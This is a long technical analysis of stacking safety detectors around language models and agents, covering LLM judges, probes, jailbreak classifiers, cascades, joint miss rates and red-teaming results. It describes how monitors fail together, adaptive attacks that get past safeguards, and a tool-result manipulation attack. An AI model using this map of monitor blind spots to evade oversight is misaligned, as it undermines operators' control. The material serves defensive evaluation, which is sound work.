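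Images and audio go through a separate checkpoint with two components of its own, because the text components cannot read them. Metere argues that no classifier can reliably tell genuine audio from data encoded as sound. The two components therefore alter every file that lacks a digital signature from a source the operator trusts.

Metere tested the system on 15 working ways of hiding data. For 14 of them, the system reduced what a receiver could recover to zero, and for the other it capped the amount. This result is for the whole system, so an operator can't use it to decide which parts to leave out. Few operators will need all ten parts. Rephrasing a message with a language model delays it and changes its wording, so it makes sense only where leaks would be very damaging.

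### Improving the detector that is already there

Before adding a detector, an operator should find out how much the same effort would improve the existing one. In Meta's private test, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first version of PromptGuard caught 21.2% of English-language attacks. The second version, at the same size, caught 97.5% and was just as fast. Its developers had narrowed its task, enlarged its training data and changed its training objective. To match that gain, a second detector added to the first version would have had to catch about 97% of the attacks it missed.

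In the agent deployment, cutting the judge's miss rate from 15% to 10% would save $125 per 1,000 tasks without adding false alarms or delay. The miss rate would have to fall to 3% to match the rule layer's net gain of $300. Yang's pack of cloud rules is a warning that, once a stage has several detectors, improving one helps only if it then catches cases the others miss.

Upkeep is another reason to improve one detector rather than run two. If maintaining the rules costs $50,000 a year and their net gain is 30 cents per task, the agent would have to handle about 167,000 tasks a year, or 460 a day, to cover that cost.

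Sometimes a stricter threshold on one detector works about as well as adding a second detector. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, while an activation probe scored the second agent before each output. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, but it also raised at least one alarm in 59% of the runs where the agent kept the secret, which is too many if every alarm stops the agent. Raghav tried two ways to reduce this false-alarm rate to about 5%. With a stricter threshold, the probe alone caught 10 of the 38 leaks. When a second detector read the same input and both had to flag a call, the best pair caught nine.

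The second detector didn't help because it missed most leaks at such strict settings, so requiring both detectors to agree discarded leaks that the probe had found. With only 38 leaks, a difference of one means little, but the comparison favoured the pairs because Raghav chose all the thresholds on the test runs themselves and the pairs had more thresholds to adjust. The experiment is weaker evidence about systems that block when either detector flags a case, since those add a detector to reduce misses rather than false alarms.

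### Several detectors at one stage, or one at each of several

Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a human or a check on the drafted reply. Zanolini (2026) reached a similar conclusion about payments in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. Monitors that read the same record failed together, so a second monitor needs a different source of information. Adding a rule engine helped.

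Placing the second detector at another stage is one way to give it different information. In the restaurant attack that Kariyappa and colleagues describe, a second reviewer of tool calls would probably approve the order as the first did, because both would rely on the same false rating. A check on the listing could catch the attack.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend that model developers spread checks this way, screening the input, the model's reasoning and the output so that one check can catch what another misses. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they attacked finished products from outside, so their results cannot separate the benefit of checking several stages from the benefit of better detectors.

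Spreading detectors across stages usually costs more in an agent, because each stage has its own volume of traffic. The tool-result classifier in the table above examines 34 results per task and has to catch 48% of the judge's misses, compared with 8% for rules at the tool call. The classifier is the better choice if many of those misses start with false information in a tool result. If the judge mostly misses bad addresses or forbidden commands, which are visible in the call, rules beside the judge will catch them at much lower cost.

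Several detectors at one stage also make sense when no other stage is suitable. Metere's hook is the only point that all outgoing text must pass through, so a detector elsewhere would miss some of it. A detector at the payment call can stop a payment, whatever caused it, but one placed later would act too late.

### Removing the risky tool

An operator can also remove the ability that makes the check necessary. In the agent deployment, the remaining harm and the judge together cost $525 per 1,000 tasks. If all of the harm comes through the email and payment tools, removing them saves the full $525. Removal is then the better choice if the tools are worth less than about 53 cents per task to the company. Adding the rule layer lowers the total to about $225, which reduces that threshold to about 23 cents.

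Most operators can restrict a tool instead of removing it. The agent could prepare payments for an employee to send, or pay only suppliers whose bank details are already on file. The second restriction would stop a payment to an attacker's new account even if no one recognised the attack. It would not stop the agent from paying a false invoice from a supplier on file, so the judge would still need to check the remaining payments.

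## Do detectors at the same stage miss the same things?

Operators often assume that two detectors' misses are unrelated when estimating how many of one detector's misses the other will catch. Under that assumption, if each detector misses 10% of harmful cases, the second misses 10% of the cases that got past the first, so 1% get past both. A third independent detector with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%.

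The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every detector in a stack misses. Multiplying the detectors' individual miss rates gives the joint rate if their misses are independent, but the result can be several times too low if they tend to miss the same cases.

### The exact joint miss rate

When two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂ examine the same harmful cases, their joint miss rate is

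p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the result of the multiplication argument, and the second corrects it for the correlation between the detectors' misses, φ. This correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated, positive if they tend to coincide, and negative if each detector tends to catch what the other misses.

The formula follows from the definition of φ. Each detector has a list with a 1 for every harmful case it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation for a detector with miss rate p is √(p(1 − p)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula, which holds for any pair of detectors because the derivation doesn't depend on how they work.

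| φ | Joint miss rate if each detector misses 10% | Joint miss rate if each detector misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the weaker pair's joint miss rate but increases the stronger pair's by a factor of 11. Multiplying individual miss rates to estimate the joint rate is therefore least reliable for accurate detectors.

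Correlated detectors can still be worth combining. At φ = 0.5, a second detector with a 10% miss rate still catches 45% of what the first one misses. It adds nothing only if it misses everything the first one misses.

φ can also be low despite complete overlap if the two miss rates are far apart. Suppose one detector misses 2% of harmful cases and the other misses 20%, including all of the first one's misses. Adding the weaker detector then catches no additional harmful cases, but φ is only 0.29, the highest value possible for those two miss rates.

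### Why separately built detectors fail together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when they hoped to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Yang cites two papers on this. Knight and Leveson (1986) measured the failures of such versions and found that they were not independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had shown that this can happen even when the teams have no contact and share no mistake, because some cases are harder than others.

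An invented example shows how. Suppose 80% of harmful cases are easy, and each of two detectors misses 1% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each detector misses 46% of those. Each detector's overall miss rate is 10%. Within each group, the detectors' misses are completely unrelated, so the joint miss rate is

0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.46² ≈ 4.2%

This joint miss rate is more than four times the 1% expected from multiplying the two detectors' miss rates, and it gives a φ of 0.36. In general, if two detectors have the same chance of missing each case, their joint miss rate exceeds the product of their miss rates by the variance of that chance across cases.

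The excess disappears if the second detector has different hard cases. If it misses 10% of both the easy group and the hard group, the joint miss rate is exactly 1%. If it does better on the group that is hard for the first detector, the joint miss rate is even lower. So an operator should look for a second detector with different hard cases, even if its overall miss rate is no better.

### One rule layer and four judges

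Yang's test of checks on tool calls used 1,119 labeled actions: 560 to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. The detectors were a layer of text-matching rules and four LLM judges. Every detector judged every action, so the multiplication argument's prediction can be compared with the actual results on the 560 dangerous actions. The figures in this table count an escalation to a human as a catch.

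| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 |

The prediction was almost exactly right for the rules and the judge, but the two judges jointly missed nearly five times as many actions as predicted. The pattern held across all the pairs, with φ between 0.15 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and between −0.04 and 0.04 for the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge.

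In the agent deployment priced earlier, a judge that misses 15% of harmful tasks leaves $375 of harm per 1,000 tasks. Adding a second detector with the same miss rate would cut that to about $56 if the two detectors' misses were unrelated. If their misses were correlated at φ = 0.43, the value from Yang's two judges, about $193 would remain.

Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Three of the four judges were Claude models from Anthropic, and the fourth was GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Yang later added a DeepSeek judge and ran it on two of the three collections of actions. Its φ was between 0.27 and 0.44 with the other judges, and 0.06 with the rules.

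It is unclear why judges miss the same actions. Two judges both missed disguised actions, such as encoded commands, less often than plain ones, which suggests that shared weakness to disguises isn't the cause, although there were few such cases. Some actions may instead be hard for any judge. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other detectors missed it, and estimated that difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the excess in joint misses, depending on which detectors were used for the score and how escalations were counted.

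### Multiplication-equivalent layers

The joint miss rate depends on both how accurate the detectors are and how much their misses overlap. To separate the two, Yang asks how many detectors that miss independently would produce the same joint miss rate, and calls this number the multiplication-equivalent layers.

Let P be the joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two detectors is √(p₁p₂). If n detectors each missed a share g of harmful cases and their misses were unrelated, their joint miss rate would be gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to P and taking logarithms gives

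n = ln P / ln g

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so

n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = (−2.96) / (−2.25) ≈ 1.3

On this logarithmic scale, the second judge therefore added about a third of what an unrelated detector with the same miss rate would have. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1, which is above 2 because φ was slightly negative.

Adding more judges helped less than an operator might expect. If an action sent to a human doesn't count as stopped, the four judges together were worth 1.65 layers and missed 19 of the 560 actions. The rule layer with one judge missed 7 to 14, depending on the judge.

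The comparison changes if a human stops every dangerous action that a detector escalates. The four judges together then missed five actions, while the rule layer with one judge missed between two and 10. Most of this change comes from GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. An operator needs to decide whether to count escalations as catches before comparing stacks, based on whether anyone will review them in time.

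The number of layers, n, is also hard to interpret when the separate miss rates differ greatly. If the less accurate detector misses everything the more accurate one misses, P equals the lower miss rate, but n is still greater than 1. Yang's 50-pattern blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions. For a judge paired with it, n would be about 1.85 even if the blocklist missed everything the judge missed. The measured values of 1.91 to 1.97 are close to the ideal of 2 mostly because the miss rates differ so much.

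A higher n also doesn't necessarily mean a better stack. Yang's extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses but left the joint misses unchanged, so a larger share of the rule layer's misses overlapped with the judges' misses. This raised φ and lowered n, although the stack let through the same actions. An operator should choose a stack by its joint miss rate and use φ or n to understand why one combination does better than another.

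### How far the rule layer's result extends

Yang did not establish that the rules and judges miss cases independently. Seven joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the prediction. Yang had also set a formal criterion for independence: a miss by the rules should change the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this criterion, and three of them could not have met it with only 560 cases, even if the misses had been completely unrelated.

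The pattern held in a repeat with different versions of the judges, although individual miss rates changed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat but wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. Pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rule layer with one judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18. An operator who changes judges may therefore need to measure their miss rates again, but can expect two judges to keep missing many of the same actions.

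Unrelated misses help only if the added detector is also reasonably accurate. On the cloud collection, the rule layer missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so even if φ were 0, it would catch only 47% of those a judge missed. On the other two collections, the rule layer missed about 6%, so it would catch about 94% of the judge's misses if φ were 0.

The rules' advantage also shrank on another research team's 558 risky code snippets, where every detector missed most cases. When rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. For pairs of judges, they were 11% to 19% of the way. Some snippets were probably hard for every kind of detector, and combining detectors that work differently helps less with those.

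A low φ on these fixed collections is also weak evidence of how long an adaptive attacker would need to find an action that gets past both detectors.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), studies attackers who adapt. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from that year. Five of the safeguards are detectors: two that look for unusual text, a guard model with 8 billion weights, and two activation probes. The other two change how the model answers. One adds an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse. The other has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer from the majority.

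An automated attacker tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, adapting its wording to each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three things in such a test.

| Quantity | What the safeguards face | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviours | The same harmful requests, in wording tailored to each safeguard | Whether an attacker can get the same answers past each one |
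| Same inputs | Identical prompts | Whether they let through the same prompts |
| Assembled stack | An attack on all of them together | How often the attacker gets past everything |

Suppose a text filter looks for odd wording and a guard model judges meaning. An attacker may be able to get the same request past the filter by phrasing it naturally and past the guard model by phrasing it cryptically, but there may be no single wording that passes both. The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to the same inputs, not to new ones an attacker searches for after the operator has combined the detectors.

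### The same behaviours, and a baseline with no safeguard

For the same behaviours, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests the attacker succeeded on against each safeguard, then calculated φ for each pair of safeguards. φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 for pairs that didn't include the guard model, which stopped almost everything. A comparison is needed to judge whether these values are strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

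They therefore also ran the attacker several times against Vicuna with no safeguard at all. The average φ between its successes on pairs of runs was 0.620. The attacker tended to succeed on the same requests each time because the model gives some harmful answers more readily than others. Safeguards couldn't have caused that agreement, so the φ for a pair of safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it is clearly above 0.620.

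No pair met that standard. Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, while the baseline varied by 0.094 depending on which two runs were compared. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171.

The safeguards aren't independent, since their φ is far above zero. But most of the overlap comes from the model and the choice of requests, so it would appear with any set of weak safeguards, and replacing one safeguard with a different kind would not remove it.

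The baseline needs to be measured over several runs. On Llama 2, where the attacker succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, the three pairs of runs gave baseline values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. No pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline when it was calculated from the first two runs, but eight pairs did when the third run was included. The baseline varied too much for either result to be meaningful.

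### The same inputs

To measure the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, collected from the attacks on all the safeguards and on the unprotected model. One text filter and one probe had a φ of 1.000, meaning they missed exactly the same cases, because neither blocked any of the prompts. Comparing either one with no safeguard at all also gave a φ of 1.000.

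Two more safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the prompts, so four of the seven safeguards did almost nothing against these attacks at thresholds meant to flag 1% of ordinary instructions. The guard model blocked 786. When two safeguards never act, the φ between them can't show whether their methods differ, so the researchers recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison.

The unprotected model is also a useful control for active detectors. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with no safeguard was still 0.965. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, because Llama 2 refused them. The probe therefore prevented very few harmful answers, and an operator who judged it by its 64% block rate would overestimate its benefit.

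### Attacks on the assembled stack

For the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the attacker against several safeguards at once. They compared its success rate with the rate predicted from the separate tests, which is the share of requests on which it had got past every one of those safeguards individually. These are the results on Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Strongest member alone |
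|---|---|---|---|
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| A probe and the added instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| A text filter and the altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The stack of six did better than its strongest member, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have predicted an even lower rate, about 14%. With all seven, too few attacks succeeded to distinguish the stack from the guard model alone.

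The researchers attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between runs could explain much of it for the pairs. The attacker succeeded on 74% of requests against the unprotected model, and two such runs had a φ of 0.62. By the formula for joint rates, the attacker would succeed in both runs on only about 67% of requests. A prediction that requires success in two separate runs is therefore about seven percentage points too low even with no safeguards to interact. The gaps for the four pairs are between seven and nine points. Whichever explanation is right, an operator can't predict a stack's resistance by comparing lists of successful attacks from separate tests.

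Test results depend on the attack method as well as the stack. The guard model looked like the strongest detector under the first attack method, letting through 3% of attempts. It let through 19% under a second method, even though that method made only about a thirtieth as many tries per request. The other six safeguards all let through fewer attacks under the second method. An operator who had tested with only the first method would have overestimated the guard model.

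These results cover two small models, now three years old, and safeguards that were mostly too weak to matter. The method is also less reliable for strong safeguards, because φ is unreliable when a detector almost never misses. Larger models with better detectors might give different values, but testing them would still require the same three measurements.

### Two results that favour combining detectors

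In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) conclude that two prompt detectors fail on largely different prompts. One is a support vector machine, a simple classifier that uses the frequency of words and short phrases. The other, Mamba-130M, is a small neural network that processes the prompt in order. On 5,924 test prompts, only 23% of the two detectors' errors overlapped. The researchers combine both kinds of detector in a system called GuardChain.

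An overlap of 23% is low enough for each detector to correct many of the other's errors, but it is much higher than chance. Majhi and colleagues don't make clear whether the 23% is a share of one detector's errors or of all the prompts that either detector got wrong. Each detector was wrong on about 4% of the prompts, so if their errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about 4% by the first measure and 2% by the second. An overlap of 23% implies a φ of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, depending on the measure. Some of Yang's judge pairs were in the same range.

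The 23% includes false alarms as well as misses. Some of the overlap may come from mislabelled test prompts, since both detectors are counted as wrong when they classify one correctly. Unlike Yang's rules, which people wrote, both detectors also learned from labelled jailbreak prompts, so gaps in those examples could have left them with the same weaknesses.

The difference between kinds of detector was clearer on unfamiliar prompts. When the test attacks came from sources outside the word-based classifiers' training data, the support vector machine missed 73% and Mamba missed only 2.5%, so Mamba caught at least 96% of the attacks that the support vector machine missed. But Mamba also wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test, so much of its advantage may come from flagging prompts more readily.

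The detector that did better on disguised text did worse on the unfamiliar sources. On prompts with altered spelling and invisible characters, a detector built on the language model Gemma 2 missed 44% of attacks, while a word-based classifier called LightGBM missed 6%. On the unfamiliar sources, the Gemma detector missed 34% and LightGBM missed 74%. Opposite strengths like these can bring two detectors' joint miss rate close to the product of their separate miss rates, or even below it. Confirming that for a given set of attacks requires counting the ones that both detectors missed.

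Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also found that different kinds of detector complement each other. They compared three detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming: an activation probe, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and another classifier about a third as large. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores did. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either detector did alone, while averaging the two classifiers' scores brought only a modest improvement.

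The probe's advantage likely comes from its access to the answering model's internal states. It did not come from different training examples, since all three detectors learned from the same kind of data and another classifier supplied the probe's training labels.

Cunningham and colleagues used a rank correlation, not φ. It compares how two detectors order the exchanges, from least to most suspicious. Two detectors can order most exchanges differently but give low scores to the same few dangerous ones, which would make the rank correlation low and φ high. The improvement from averaging is more direct evidence that the probe helps, although the researchers chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used to test it. Equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so choosing the weights this way probably didn't create the improvement.

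### Why the results differ

The four studies agree that detectors' separate miss rates are not enough to predict how often they will all miss the same case. The studies also give some support to combining detectors that work in different ways. Yang's rules, Anthropic's probe and GuardChain's word-based classifier each caught cases that a detector of another kind missed. But misses can still be correlated when the methods differ, as the 23% overlap shows.

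The figures themselves can't be ranked against one another, because each study measured a different kind of overlap.

| Study | Cases | What the comparison measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Fixed collection of agent actions | Misses on the same actions | φ of 0.15 to 0.60 for judge pairs, about 0 for rules and a judge |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Attacks tailored to each safeguard | Success on the same requests | φ of 0.49 to 0.65, against 0.62 with no safeguard |
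| Majhi and colleagues | Fixed collection of prompts | All errors, including false alarms | 23% overlap |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Recorded red-teaming exchanges | Order of the detectors' scores | Probe and classifier less correlated than two classifiers |

Yang and Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of layered safeguards seem to disagree most. Yang found a clear difference between kinds of pair, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair that stood out from the baseline. One reason is that they count failures differently. Yang counts a miss whenever the detector allows a dangerous action. Alotaibi and Ahmed count an attack as successful only if the safeguard lets it through and the model then gives a harmful answer. The model's own refusals therefore affect all their results, and these refusals are the same whichever safeguard is in place. This is why their study needs a baseline with no safeguard.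 Yang's doesn't, because without a detector all 560 dangerous actions in the test would count as misses.

Yang says that the φ values of the judge pairs are similar in size to those in an earlier version of the layered-safeguards paper. The similarity means little, because that version described its safeguards as failing on the same inputs when each had been tested on different prompts. The revised version corrects this.

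An operator can calculate φ from the same test that counts how many of one detector's misses another catches, but the test needs enough cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful cases. Out of 300, both should miss about three if their misses are unrelated and about 15 if φ is 0.43. A test of that size is usually enough to tell these apart, but not to distinguish a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 2%. Even with 1,000 cases and 10 joint misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If attackers can adapt, the operator also has to attack the complete stack, preferably with more than one method.

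## How are several detectors at one stage combined?

Counting the cases that all the detectors miss suits a system that blocks a case when any detector flags it. An operator can also block a case only when all the detectors flag it, add their scores, or run a cascade, in which the detectors that need more compute examine only the cases that the lighter ones score as suspicious. The same two detectors can produce very different numbers of misses and false alarms depending on the rule.

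### Either, both or the average

The assistant in the earlier example handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Its detector misses 10% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Suppose the operator adds a second detector with the same error rates. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates, f₁ and f₂ the false-positive rates, P the joint miss rate, and f₁₂ the share of harmless exchanges that both detectors flag.

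- If the system blocks when either detector flags, its miss rate is P and its false-positive rate is f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂.
- If it blocks only when both flag, its miss rate is m₁ + m₂ − P and its false-positive rate is f₁₂.

A third rule takes a weighted average of the two scores and compares it with a single threshold. Its error rates depend on how the scores are spread. Suppose each detector's scores for harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful ones follow the same curve shifted upwards. A detector used alone with a threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and if it misses 10% of harmful ones, their average score is 4.37. If the two detectors' scores also have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 3.2% of harmful exchanges get past both detectors, which corresponds to a φ of 0.25.

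A harmless exchange may get a high score from one detector by chance, but it is less likely to get high scores from both. The average of the two scores therefore varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of √((1 + 0.5)/2) ≈ 0.87, so the operator can lower the threshold to 2.68 and still flag only 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The average rule blocks an exchange that scores 2.9 on both detectors, though it would pass each one separately. An exchange that scores 3.2 and 0.5 averages 1.85 and passes, even though one detector flagged it.

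| Rule | Harmful exchanges caught, thresholds at 3.09 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges caught if each rule blocks 1,000 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Block if either flags | 97 | 1,945 | 95 |
| Block only if both flag | 83 | 54 | 96 |
| Equal-weight average (threshold 2.68) | 97 | 1,000 | 97 |

With the detectors' original thresholds, one of the first two rules for combining them looks strict and the other lenient. Most of that difference disappears once the operator resets the thresholds so that every rule blocks 1,000 harmless exchanges. Averaging then catches the most harmful exchanges, but only one or two more in every 100.

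These results depend on the two detectors being equally good and looking for the same thing. If one is much weaker, requiring both to agree misses much of what the better one catches, as happened in Raghav's test of probes on agents that leaked secrets. If the detectors look for different hazards, averaging their scores is a mistake. An email that contains a card number should score high on a card-number detector and low on a jailbreak detector, and the low score has no bearing on whether the card number should go out. Blocking when either detector flags is the natural rule in that case, and it is also the simplest rule for a text pattern or an LLM judge that returns only a verdict.

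Averaging also requires scores on a common scale. Cunningham and colleagues average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated chance of harm. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to p but 2.3 to the log-odds, so a nearly certain detector has more influence on the result than it would if probabilities were averaged.

### What a cascade saves, and what it can't recover

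The rule that both detectors must flag has a practical advantage. If the first detector passes an exchange, the second can't change the outcome, so there is no need to run it. A cascade uses this to save compute. If the first step costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂

The classifier in the chat deployment priced earlier cost about $110 per million exchanges. Suppose a first detector costs a third as much, $37, and escalates 5% of traffic to the classifier. The cascade costs 37 + 0.05 × 110 ≈ $42. Blocking when either detector flags would cost almost $147, because the classifier would have to examine everything the first detector passes, which is nearly all the traffic.

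The first detector in a cascade can be fairly poor. Suppose it misses 30% of harmful exchanges when its threshold is set to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Because its flags only trigger a second check, the operator can lower the threshold until it flags 5% of harmless exchanges. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, it then misses only 2.4% of the harmful ones.

But the cascade can never catch what its first step passes. If the first step misses a share m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second lets through a share a of those it receives, the cascade's miss rate is

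m₁ + (1 − m₁) · a

Here a is about 9%, so the cascade misses about 11%. Even a perfect second step would leave a miss rate of 2.4%.

Compared with running the second detector on everything, this cascade catches 89 harmful exchanges instead of 90 and blocks about 500 harmless ones instead of 1,000. At the chat deployment's prices, it saves $68 a day in compute and about $240 in wrongful refusals, but the extra harmful exchange costs $500, so the cascade is worse overall. The operator should therefore also lower the second threshold. If the cascade blocks 1,000 harmless exchanges, it catches about 92 harmful ones, more than the second detector alone, and still costs less to run.

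An operator with a fixed budget can use the cost formula to find what share of exchanges to escalate. With $60 to spend per million exchanges, the cascade above could escalate (60 − 37) / 110, or about 21% of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025) on the best way to combine several monitors within a cost limit. Cunningham and colleagues' own systems use a simpler design, which they tested by paying people to attack it.

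### Anthropic's two cascades

Anthropic's exchange classifier was harder to get past than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute, so Anthropic needed a cascade. The first cascade had two exchange classifiers. The first was an internal model that cost about a third as much to run as the second, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

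If the second classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433

The first step accounts for 0.333 / 0.433 of this, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of this reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, which had already cut the second classifier's compute by a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3 (1 / 0.433), but its inputs are rounded, so an exact match would be unlikely.

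The first step uses 77% of the compute, so escalating half as much traffic would save only 12%. The next design instead replaces the first classifier with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute.

In this production design, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score is above a threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system uses

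final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = +0.65, and the system refuses. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the result is −0.25, and the reply continues. A sufficiently negative classifier score can therefore cancel the probe's alarm. The classifier can't change the outcome when the probe's score is low, because those exchanges never reach it.

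Keeping the probe's score in the final decision is useful because the two detectors tend to pick up different things. On the recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that this kind of cascade could stop more attacks than running the classifier on everything, using a hundredth of the compute. The saving on live traffic is smaller. In a month of shadow deployment from 1 December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the classifier did about an eighteenth of the work it would have done alone. The system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, which means the combined score cleared about 99% of what the probe had escalated.

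Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The table compares it with its three predecessors, with the compute used by the oldest system's safeguards set to 100.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
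| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

The fall in compute is large and follows directly from the design. The vulnerability rates are much less certain, because the last three are based on only two, five and one vulnerabilities. If the two cascades were equally easy to attack, chance alone would produce a split at least as favourable to the production design as one vulnerability against five about half the time. Even for the comparison with the oldest system, where the split was one against 13, the same probability is about 15%. Finding one more vulnerability in the production design would have raised its rate above those of the two systems before it.

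The tests differed in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments to testers for the first cascade, and the production design guarded a newer model than the others. The production design did well by another measure, as testers took 30 hours to find its one vulnerability, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. The count for the first cascade leaves out the universal attacks that experts outside the bounty program found.

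The production design appears to cost far less than the earlier cascade and is probably about as hard to attack. But it refuses 0.050% of traffic instead of 0.036%, or 140 more exchanges per million.

### GuardChain

Anthropic's first step can only pass an exchange or escalate it. The steps of GuardChain, which Majhi and colleagues built to screen prompts for jailbreaks, can also block. The first step is a set of text patterns. The second is LightGBM, a word-based classifier that runs on a CPU. The third is Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a GPU.

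LightGBM gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to Mamba. On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, the patterns decided about 18% of cases, LightGBM 80% and Mamba 1.9%.

On these prompts, GuardChain's F1 score was 0.911, lower than that of either of its learned detectors alone (0.968 for LightGBM and 0.960 for Mamba). The patterns are the most likely cause, since adding them to LightGBM, without Mamba, reduced F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, which means about three times as many errors for each attack caught. On deliberately misspelled prompts, where the patterns decided only about 4% of cases, F1 fell by 0.006. A step that can give a final verdict needs to be accurate on every case it decides, because no later step can correct it. GuardChain would probably have done better if a pattern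 match had only raised a prompt's score or escalated the prompt.

GuardChain was also slower than Mamba alone, averaging 32.8 milliseconds per prompt compared with 24.3 for Mamba on its GPU. Its advantage is its lower price. Majhi and colleagues put LightGBM at $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba at $6.80. Since LightGBM examines about 82% of these prompts and Mamba 1.9%, the cascade costs about $2.40 per million prompts.

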